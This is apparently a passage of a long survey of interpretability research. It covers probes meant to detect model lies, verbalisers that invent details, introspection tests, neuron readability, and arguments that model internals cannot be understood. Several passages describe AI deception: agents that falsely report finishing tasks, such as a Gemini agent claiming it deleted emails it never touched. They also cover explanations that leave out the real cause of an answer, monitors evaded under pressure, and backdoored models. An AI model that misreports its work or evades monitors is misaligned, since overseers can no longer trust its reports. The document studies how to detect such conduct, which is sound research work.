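A probe that could detect lies would be especially useful in such an audit, but lie detection is also where probes have had the most trouble. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes and a variant of one of them. The researchers had three language models answer factual questions, first as an ordinary assistant and then in a role such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*.

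The results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the first test, each answer followed the instructions that had produced it. A probe could do well by detecting whether the prompt mentioned a flat-earther, so in the second test the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same role-play prompt. In the third, the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one didn't. A prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, with "[11]" and "(13)" as the two answers.

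These are the scores for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the role-play prompt | False answer follows the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Facts stated after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
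| The model's reply when asked whether it lied | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| "Yes" and "no" in reply to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Facts, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly (the new probe) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Most scores in the last column are far below 0.5. An uninformative probe would score about 0.5. A score of 0.05 means that the probe ranked the false answer as more truthful nearly every time, so it was responding strongly to something other than honesty, probably obedience. Honesty and obedience had usually gone together in the probes' training data.

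The comparison also shows that a probing method can work well in one setting and poorly in another. Barez and colleagues describe a probe built from a similar yes-or-no question that scored over 0.99 at recognising when a model with a planted backdoor was about to misbehave. On the role-play data, the probe built from "Are you a helpful AI?" did little better than guessing.

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, because a user may be misled whether or not the model is playing a character. One could object that a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying, any more than an actor is, and a developer who cares only about intentional deception might not count all of the role-play results as failures. The objection doesn't apply to the square brackets, where no character was involved. The new probe passed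 every test, but its designers had built its training data to separate truth from obedience, and they expect other confusions to turn up.

Many probes learn to detect whether a model was told to be honest or to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows why this differs from detecting lies. Suppose a model receives each instruction equally often, and lies in 5% of cases when told to be honest and 60% when told to deceive. The instruction then matches the model's behaviour in only (0.95 + 0.60) / 2 = 77.5% of cases. In one check, probes could identify the instruction even from responses that made no claim.

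Researchers disagree about whether one general lie detector is possible. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one kind of truth did poorly on flattery and on cases where the user had asked for lies, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well as the best specialised ones. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues found that a universal probe improved results by only 0.032, against 0.108 when they matched a probe to each type of deception. They chose the matches after seeing the results, which inflates the larger figure, though tests on synthetic data suggested that a gain of that size was achievable. Both studies imply that a probe's training data should cover the kind of deception it is meant to catch.

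### How many lies would a probe catch?

AUROC is a poor guide to how a probe would perform in use, because an operator has to choose a threshold and accept the false alarms that result. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for specific thresholds. The researchers gave AI agents everyday tasks under pressure and compared what each agent told the user with a record of what it had done. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the relevant ones.

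Their probe for false claims had an excellent AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs by Gemini models. Its detection rates were less impressive:

| False alarms per harmless turn | False claims caught | All types of deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 18% |
| 2% | 57% | 36% |
| 5% | 100% | 74% |

The false alarm rate is per turn, but the detection rate is per run, and runs averaged 16 turns across the benchmark. If alarms were independent, a 5% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, of harmless runs of that length. Alarms probably cluster, so the real figure may be lower, but the perfect detection rate would still come with false alarms on many harmless runs.

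Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The results therefore show that a second model's activations can help detect a false report, but they don't show what was happening inside Gemini when it wrote one.

### In what sense are these methods independent?

Anthropic justifies examining internals by comparing models with people, who can't describe all the workings of their own brains, even if they are neuroscientists. But researchers can study internals without taking any view on whether a model has insight into itself, because they don't use its statements about itself as data. The evidence for the two paths a model uses to add numbers consists of feature activity on thousands of sums and the effects of changing features. Researchers could check the model's account of carrying the 1 against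 that evidence.

Some of this work involves models that can't give self-reports. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal down into waves. The network output only answers to sums, and researchers worked out its method by examining its internals.

A method can be independent of a model's self-reports and still use the model's other output. Patching, for example, measures how a model's answer changes. Von Klinski and colleagues used the model's ordinary answers to decide what counts as a lie. An answer such as "the Earth is round" is about the Earth, so a researcher can use it to learn how the model normally answers without trusting anything the model says about itself.

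The probe based on asking the model whether it lied is a borderline case. Its designers labelled each example by whether they had instructed the model to be honest or deceptive, so they didn't have to believe its reply. However, the probe reads the activation at the word "yes" or "no", and that activation almost certainly contains information about which word it was. The probe may therefore partly reflect the model's own answer, and anyone who wanted evidence independent of self-report would need to check that the probe still worked when the answer was false.

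## Where does a model's own account come back into interpretability work?

Researchers can study a model's internals without relying on its self-reports, but they increasingly use language models for part of the work. A language model may name a feature, answer questions about an activation or predict the result of a patching experiment. Most of these outputs aren't self-reports, because the model is describing something a researcher has given it. Any that are self-reports bring the weaknesses of self-reports into interpretability. The others can still be wrong too, so how far they can be trusted depends largely on how researchers check them.

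### Naming a feature

Sparse autoencoders produce far more features than people can label by hand, so researchers often use a language model to suggest the labels. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, researchers first automated labeling in 2023 for single neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, and later for sparse autoencoder features.

A second language model, called a simulator, then helps to score the suggested label. It receives the label and a passage, and predicts how active the feature will be on each word. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the best label as the one with the highest average correlation between predicted and actual activity.

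Suppose a feature in the bank's model has the label "poor district", and a six-word passage names one poor district and one wealthy one. The simulator predicts activity only on the poor district. If the feature is active only there, the correlation is 1. If it is equally active on both districts, the correlation drops to 0.63, and the label "names of districts" would score higher.

In practice, labels are often rough. The public labels that Li and colleagues used as their reference had an average correlation of only 0.43, and a label that predicts well on one kind of text may fail on another. The score also reflects only when a feature is active, so researchers still need steering to find out what the feature does. The labelling model works from passages and activity levels, not from the studied model's account of itself, so it could also label the features of a network that had never produced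 text.

### Labels for probes

Researchers can use a model's testimony more directly when they label a probe's training examples. The bank's researcher took her labels from official statistics, but there are none for lies. Some researchers therefore tell a model to lie and label whatever it writes as a lie, which assumes that the model obeys. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided that assumption by using the model's ordinary answers as the standard.

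It is risky to ask the model for its reasons and use the reply as the label. Suppose the district caused 100 refusals, but the model's replies mention the district in only 10 of them. A probe that matched those labels perfectly would miss the district's influence in the other 90, yet its measured accuracy would be 100%. The researcher could avoid this by changing the district in each application, rerunning the model and labelling each case by whether the decision changed.

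### Turning activations into sentences

Verbalisers produce sentences instead of scores. The simplest ones, such as Patchscopes and SelfIE, need no extra training. A researcher takes an activation from one run and inserts it into the model while it processes a different prompt, such as a request to define a word. The researcher then reads the continuation. The results depend heavily on the settings. When Li and colleagues tried SelfIE, they had to test five strengths for the inserted activation and keep the best description.

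LatentQA instead trains a language model to accept activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this training to a wider range of tasks. In one demonstration, a model had learned to make users guess the word "tree" without saying it. A second model, the oracle, received the first model's activations and identified both the aim of the game and the secret word.

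*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training for such an oracle as a combination of question-and-answer conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and practice in predicting the words before or after a stretch of activations. The ability to predict those words makes oracles hard to evaluate. If an oracle is asked whether an applicant lives in a poor district, it might reconstruct the address from the activation and then answer from its own knowledge of the area. The answer would be right even if the bank's model had never connected that address with poverty.

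Researchers can check for this by giving the verbaliser the original text instead of the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, for some tasks, descriptions of activations seemed to add nothing to what the verbaliser could get from the text. A good test therefore needs a fact that can't be inferred from the text.

### Descriptions with invented details

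In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic found a way to train a verbaliser without writing a correct description for every activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair it with a second language model, the reconstructor. The verbaliser describes an activation h, and the reconstructor uses only the description to produce an estimate h′. After some initial training on example summaries, the verbaliser earns the reward

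−|h − h′|²

so it does best when its description lets the reconstructor recover the activation accurately. Both h and h′ have length 1. The reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and −2 for one at right angles to the original.

The descriptions contain real information, but also a lot that is made up. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four verbalisers Anthropic had released. One language model used only the description to answer questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense. Another split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text.

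| Model whose activations the verbaliser describes | Questions answered correctly from the description | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

According to one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage gave someone's real name, but it listed the wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

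Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected training to reduce such inventions, because deleting true claims damages the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But when Lek and colleagues trained verbalisers for three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The reward depends on the whole description, so a made-up name can be rewarded if it helps the reconstructor in some other way, perhaps by indicating that an unusual name belongs there. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists the verbaliser's habits as a language model among the possible causes of invented details.

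Some useful information also does not increase the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor must still give a single answer, and the two remaining directions cancel out. Its expected error is 2, the same as without any description.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and the description to help clean it up. If the noisy copy could be north or east, the description "east or west" is enough to identify east, so it earns a reward. In three models, this preserved much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also report changes that reduce false claims. They found that results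 on every test of auditing ability improved early in training, but that long training could make some worse.

The percentages for unsupported claims probably overstate the problem, since Lek and colleagues checked the claims against the text, not the activation. In Claude's medical case, a judge who saw only the prompt might have marked a description that mentioned pre-eclampsia as unsupported, even though it would have been right about the internals. For a similar reason, the post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call an implausible description false. However, the three invented names are hard to defend on these grounds.

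A verbaliser of this kind is trained separately from the model under study, which stays unchanged, so the verbaliser's descriptions are not self-reports. But they share the main weakness of self-reports, which is that language models are very good at writing sentences that sound right.

### Models trained to explain themselves

Li and colleagues went a step further and trained models to describe their own computations. They used three types of question, each with an answer that they could obtain by an existing method:

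- What kinds of input activate this direction in the model? The answers came from feature labels.
- If an activation from another input replaces the one at this layer and word, does the output change, and to what? The answers came from patching.
- If part of the input disappears, does the output change, and to what? The researchers deleted that part and reran the model.

They then trained several models to answer such questions about the same target, to test what they call the privileged access hypothesis. It holds that a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. "Privileged access" here means only this relative advantage in accuracy. The model doesn't have to be aware of anything, and its explanations can still be wrong.

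The target model for the second and third types of question was Qwen3-8B. In the third type, a hint was removed from the end of a multiple-choice question.

| Explainer | Patching results predicted exactly | Effects of removing the hint predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer changed in about half. This fits the results of the earlier hint experiments. Training on checked answers greatly improved the predictions, so the failure isn't permanent.

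It is less clear whether the advantage is "privileged" in any deep sense. At describing features of Llama-3.1-8B, the model itself scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, but Llama-3-8B, the close predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers began by matching its activations to the target's. Li and colleagues suggest that similarity between the explainer's activations and the target's helps. The advantage may therefore come largely from reading activations in a familiar format, which a closely related model can also do. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* reports that a small model from the Qwen family outperformed verbalisers matched to the larger models whose activations it described.

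Li and colleagues trained only the explainer and left the target unchanged, so the explainer is also a modified copy. If the bank used this method, the copy would be explaining the original's decisions. Li and colleagues say that people must always validate such explanations with more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high. That is clearly right for the patching questions, where the best explainer was wrong about a third of the time, but an auditor could still use its predictions to choose which experiments to run first.

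### Testing a self-report from the inside

The methods described so far use language to help explain a model's internals. Researchers can also examine the internals to judge a model's self-report. Plunkett and colleagues showed that models could report preferences they had learned only from examples of choices, but did not show whether those reports drew on the process that made the choices.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, require two things of introspection. The report must match the model's behaviour, and it must be grounded, meaning that it arises from the process it describes. (They call the first property "faithfulness", though it is only accuracy and so weaker than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.)

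They trained Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa's choices between washing machines. At an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, the model's choices already correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. At a later checkpoint, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Removing parts of the added training layer by layer suggested that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network, perhaps to where the parts that put things into words could use them.

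The researchers then built 32 pairs of models by training both checkpoints on the same new character. In each pair both models chose well, but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported its preferences accurately. For every model, they scored how much each newly trained component contributed to the choices and, separately, to the reports. They used a form of Integrated Gradients applied to parts of the network. Bilodeau and colleagues had tested the method on inputs, where it did badly.

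The similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 means an identical pattern. Since the scores are only estimates, the researchers checked them by switching on only the components that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the training's effect on the other task returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover a given share of the effect.

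This test would work even if a model stated its preferences in a code nobody understood. But the scores for the two groups overlap, so an auditor can't yet use the test to tell whether a particular model is introspecting. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one that gets the right answer through an unrelated process. Every accurate model in this comparison also came from the later checkpoint, so some of the difference could reflect longer training rather than introspection.

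### When an explanation omits the cause

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) asks what would count as evidence that a model's explanation draws on the real cause of its answer. In its experiments, attributing a wrong answer to a domain expert in the prompt raised the rate at which three models chose that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert less than 2% of the time, and the fourth did so 6.4% of the time.

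The explanation may omit the expert because the computation that writes it never uses that information, or because it uses the information without naming it. The transcript looks the same in both cases. It shows that the explanation left out a cause of the answer, so the hint experiments are still evidence against relying on self-reports. But it can't show whether that cause also influenced the explanation, which would matter to an auditor who suspects concealment.

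Looking inside the model doesn't guarantee an answer either, since three common kinds of evidence can mislead. A few components may account for most of an effect because they matter for writing any fluent text. Moving an activation from the answer to the explanation may disturb the explanation regardless of what the activation contains. And a researcher may be able to read the expert's choice from an activation that the model doesn't use. Eftekharizadeh's standard is to compare each result with a control that is as similar as possible but lacks the particular information, and to count only the excess over the control as evidence.

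Activations from a run with the original expert opinion moved the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale. In a control, activations from a run in which the expert had named another option moved them by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on what the expert had said. Without the control, the first result would have looked like evidence of use.

In another test, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in Llama-3.2-3B that predicted the expert's choice very well. Removing it affected the explanation more than removing a random direction with similar geometry did. But removing a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels had 61% to 76% as much effect, and the standard allowed less than half.

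None of the three main models met the standard. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, met it on one measure, but in that test the real intervention changed the activations about 3 times as much as one control and 12 times as much as the other. Eftekharizadeh rightly concludes that use of the expert's opinion is "not established", since the explanation might draw on it through an untested route. The models were also small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

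### Which representations reach words

One reason for such omissions may be that most of what a model represents isn't in a form it can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part that is. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation would make a model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, it uses

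J = average of (change in final-layer activations ÷ small change in this layer's activations)

The average covers a thousand prompts and all later positions in each. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, the list reflects what the activation generally disposes the model to say, not just its effect in one context.

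When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the lens before the model named it. They replaced the "Soccer" direction with the one for "Rugby", and the model said it had thought of rugby. The lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words, which makes this result less surprising.

In a more informative test, Gurnee and colleagues extracted the model's full representation of a concept and separated the part that a few of the lens's directions could express from the rest. The expressible part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest at equal strength did so in only 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the expressible part.

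A model's report can also conflict with its other processing. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the reportable representation of Spanish with that of French while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, Claude said French, but when it continued the passage, it wrote in Spanish. The commentary suggests that Claude's wrong account of how it adds numbers may reflect a similar split, but notes that the evidence is still thin.

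Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool. In its basic form it finds only concepts that a single token can name, and most of the results come from Anthropic's own models, although Neel Nanda has independently replicated some of them on an open model. A representation that a model can put into words also doesn't always appear in its output. When Claude received fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fraud" that the model's answer didn't necessarily include.

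### What keeps a method independent

A method that uses text from a language model is independent of self-reports to the extent that researchers check that text by prediction or intervention. The check has to cover the particular claim. If an activation can be reconstructed well from a verbaliser's description, the description carries information about the activation as a whole, but individual names in it may still be wrong. Asking another language model whether the description is convincing tests only its plausibility.

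If a verbaliser's explanation attributes the bank model's refusal of an applicant to her district, the researcher should treat that explanation as a hypothesis and test it by patching. The model's own statement about missed payments needs a separate test before the researcher relies on it.

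## How strong is the case that the internals cannot be understood?

Someone who says that nobody can understand the internals of a language model may mean any of four things:

- Nobody understands these models now.
- Nobody will ever understand a large model completely.
- Nobody will understand one well enough for a stated safety purpose, such as ruling out that it deceives its users.
- Nobody could understand one even in principle, however good the tools.

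Proof that understanding is impossible in principle would settle all four. If the proof ruled out only complete understanding, it would still be unclear how much researchers can learn and whether that is enough to be useful.

Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts the claim as it applies to current models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he writes that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses one word over another. Barez and colleagues warn that understanding may fall even further behind as models grow. But research can also narrow the gap, so a regulator who relies on this claim should expect to revisit it often.

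### The argument from complexity

In their 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability studies models at the wrong scale. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. The weather and the brain are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact and the whole has properties that no single part has. Hendrycks and Hiscott say language models are complex systems too, and that this complexity makes them both more powerful and harder to understand.

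They then argue from size. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. They reason that if a text that short captured what the model does, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

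A model's size is a strong argument against summing up the whole model in a paragraph. But engineers understand programs with millions of lines of code without any one person knowing every line, because they can look up each part when they need it. Many useful explanations also cover only one decision. For example, one sentence can describe the path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The argument from size therefore supports only the claim that complete understanding is out of reach, and mainly for a single reader.

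Hendrycks and Hiscott add that people often can't explain their own choices, such as why they took one parking space instead of the next. The arguments from complexity and size don't depend on this comparison, since they would apply just as well to an image classifier that produces no text.

### Prediction and search

Other sceptics appeal to computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find out its outcome is to run it. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years from now without simulating the years in between, but ecologists often have no such shortcut for an ecosystem. The sceptics expect advanced AI systems to resemble ecosystems, so the most efficient way to learn what a system will do in a situation would be to put it there and watch. They cite the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to build a predictive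 model of the brain from its smallest parts, as a warning.

Nobody has shown that AI systems are irreducible in this sense. Even if they are, irreducibility limits prediction more than explanation. In a simple cellular automaton, each cell in a row turns black or white depending on its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. The rule has only eight cases and is easy to learn, but for some of these rules, nobody knows how to find the millionth row without working through the earlier ones. Ecologists, too, can often explain changes they couldn't have predicted.

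A developer who wants to predict what a model will do has more reason to worry about irreducibility than an applicant who asks why the bank refused her, since she wants an explanation of something that has already happened. The sceptics accept that researchers might reach a detailed causal understanding with enough time, and they expect simpler, rougher models to make reliable predictions of limited scope. Their argument therefore concerns practical limits and doesn't show that understanding is impossible in principle.

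Another difficulty is finding circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Finding the smallest circuit among 100 components by brute force might require testing all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion tests a second, this would take about 40 trillion years. Faster methods skip most of the combinations and may miss the smallest circuit.

Proofs that a search is hard usually concern the worst case, and a trained network may be easier to search. An explanation also doesn't have to be the smallest possible to be right. Lindsey and colleagues swapped the "California" features into the Dallas prompt and got "Sacramento" without first proving that they had the smallest circuit.

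### Are single neurons readable?

Much of the recent optimism is about single neurons. Many researchers had given up on them because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things, and had turned to sparse autoencoders to untangle the mixture. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field, including Cammarata himself, misread the evidence. The famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it is also active for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Other neurons first respond to something narrow, then to related things as training continues. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

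Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on choices such as how many weak activations to count. For example, one neuron activates strongly on text about the *Titanic*, but its weak activations also include text about other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata also has a stake in the answer because he works for Goodfire, which was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK.

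Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 90% isn't directly comparable to the figure from 2023, when a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons in the early language model GPT-2 XL interpretable. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. With a sample of that size, chance alone could move the result by about 4 percentage points either way. Both the standard and the tools had changed since 2023, so it isn't clear how much of the rise comes from each.

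Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the new standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of Cammarata's examples still look to Nanda like neurons that each have unrelated meanings, and he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

A vague label can seem to fit almost anything, so a better test of a description is whether it predicts what the neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, ran such tests at Goodfire in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many perceptron blocks, or "experts". Given a neuron's description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado, for example, is fairly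 easy to tell apart from it.

In a second, harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

Tigges and colleagues also found that the strongest activations affect the model's predictions most and are the easiest to describe. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations, the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

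Some support has come from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both when a text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", so the mixture is less arbitrary than it looks. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

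Even if every neuron is readable, there may be too many of them for anyone to understand the whole model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the four families of ordinary models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

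| Model family | Size in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The same post reports that Goodfire's measurement left out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, instead of 7.8%. The post comes from a new account, and nobody has confirmed its results yet. A promised test of the 90% figure is still to come.

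If ten words were enough to describe each neuron, describing all the neurons needed for one token in the largest Gemma model would take almost three million words. A researcher who only wants to know why a model wrote "refuse" instead of "approve" could probably ignore most of those neurons. But the count supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about complete understanding, which is probably out of reach for any one person even if each neuron has a short, accurate label.

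### What the record of failures covers

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from experience that interpretability has generated excitement for more than a decade but almost no returns. They give five examples, four of which are attempts to understand internals. Feature visualisations are meant to show what activates a neuron in an image classifier, but many are too strange to interpret. A pattern that researchers found in one neuron of the language model BERT vanished when they tried another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but these performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The fourth attempt is sparse autoencoders.

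They do count a failure of attribution against mechanistic interpretability, because their remaining example is saliency maps, a post-hoc attribution method. They write that the maps barely changed when layers of the network were randomized. In Adebayo and colleagues' original tests, this was true of Guided Backpropagation but not of plain gradients. The other four examples don't depend on this one, so the argument is only slightly weaker without it.

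A more serious problem is that the list leaves out the circuit that leads from "Dallas" to "Austin". Amodei had used it as evidence for optimism only a month earlier, and Hendrycks and Hiscott discuss his essay without mentioning the circuit. Their conclusion that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is defensible only if practical uses are all that count as returns.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's most relevant example is sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was giving work on them lower priority after disappointing results. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a simple baseline, at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't say how large the gap was. A probe also reads activations, so DeepMind had found that a simple way of reading internals worked better than a complicated one.

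There is other evidence against sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts that features that had seemed clear turned out to be much vaguer. A feature that researchers took to mean "God" might also be active on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to God. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that a model's ordinary neurons provide as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder does, which makes it less clear why researchers need the extra network.

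These are good reasons to doubt sparse autoencoders. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that these tools may fail because models don't work with neat, human concepts at all. That is possible, but the recent studies of neurons make it less likely, since they found recognisable concepts without using a sparse autoencoder.

### Well enough for which purpose?

The best argument in Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay is that a simplified account of a model keeps the main patterns but loses the rare cases, which are often where the danger is. A researcher might correctly explain 99% of the bank model's decisions and still miss an unusual combination of inputs that makes it approve a fraudulent application.

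Nanda makes a similar objection to Cammarata's work. In Hindustan Times, he imagines that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when a representation of socks is also active. This absurd example shows why a correct label for every neuron wouldn't be enough. The few per cent of poles that nobody has explained also matter, since 3% of a million is 30,000. Weak activations matter too, because they are harder to describe and could still affect rare behaviour.

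testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but points out that researchers originally hoped mechanistic interpretability would help them anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in a situation unlike anything in the data.

Results for more modest purposes are mixed but useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

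The same study examined methods meant to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Most of them seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. A developer who only checked whether the model still answered dangerous questions could easily have missed this. But internal monitors can also fail when a model is under pressure to evade them.

Amodei has a much more ambitious goal, an "MRI for AI" that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. He also wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

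The work he described was a long way from that. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the researchers had found perhaps 3%. They had traced only a few circuits, by hand, out of the millions he expected to exist. His forecast therefore depends mostly on continued progress, and he worried that AI might advance too quickly for interpretability to catch up.

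He also has a commercial interest. He wrote that Anthropic would try to gain an advantage from interpretability in industries where customers need explanations for decisions, and noted that the law already prevents some uses of opaque models in mortgage assessment.

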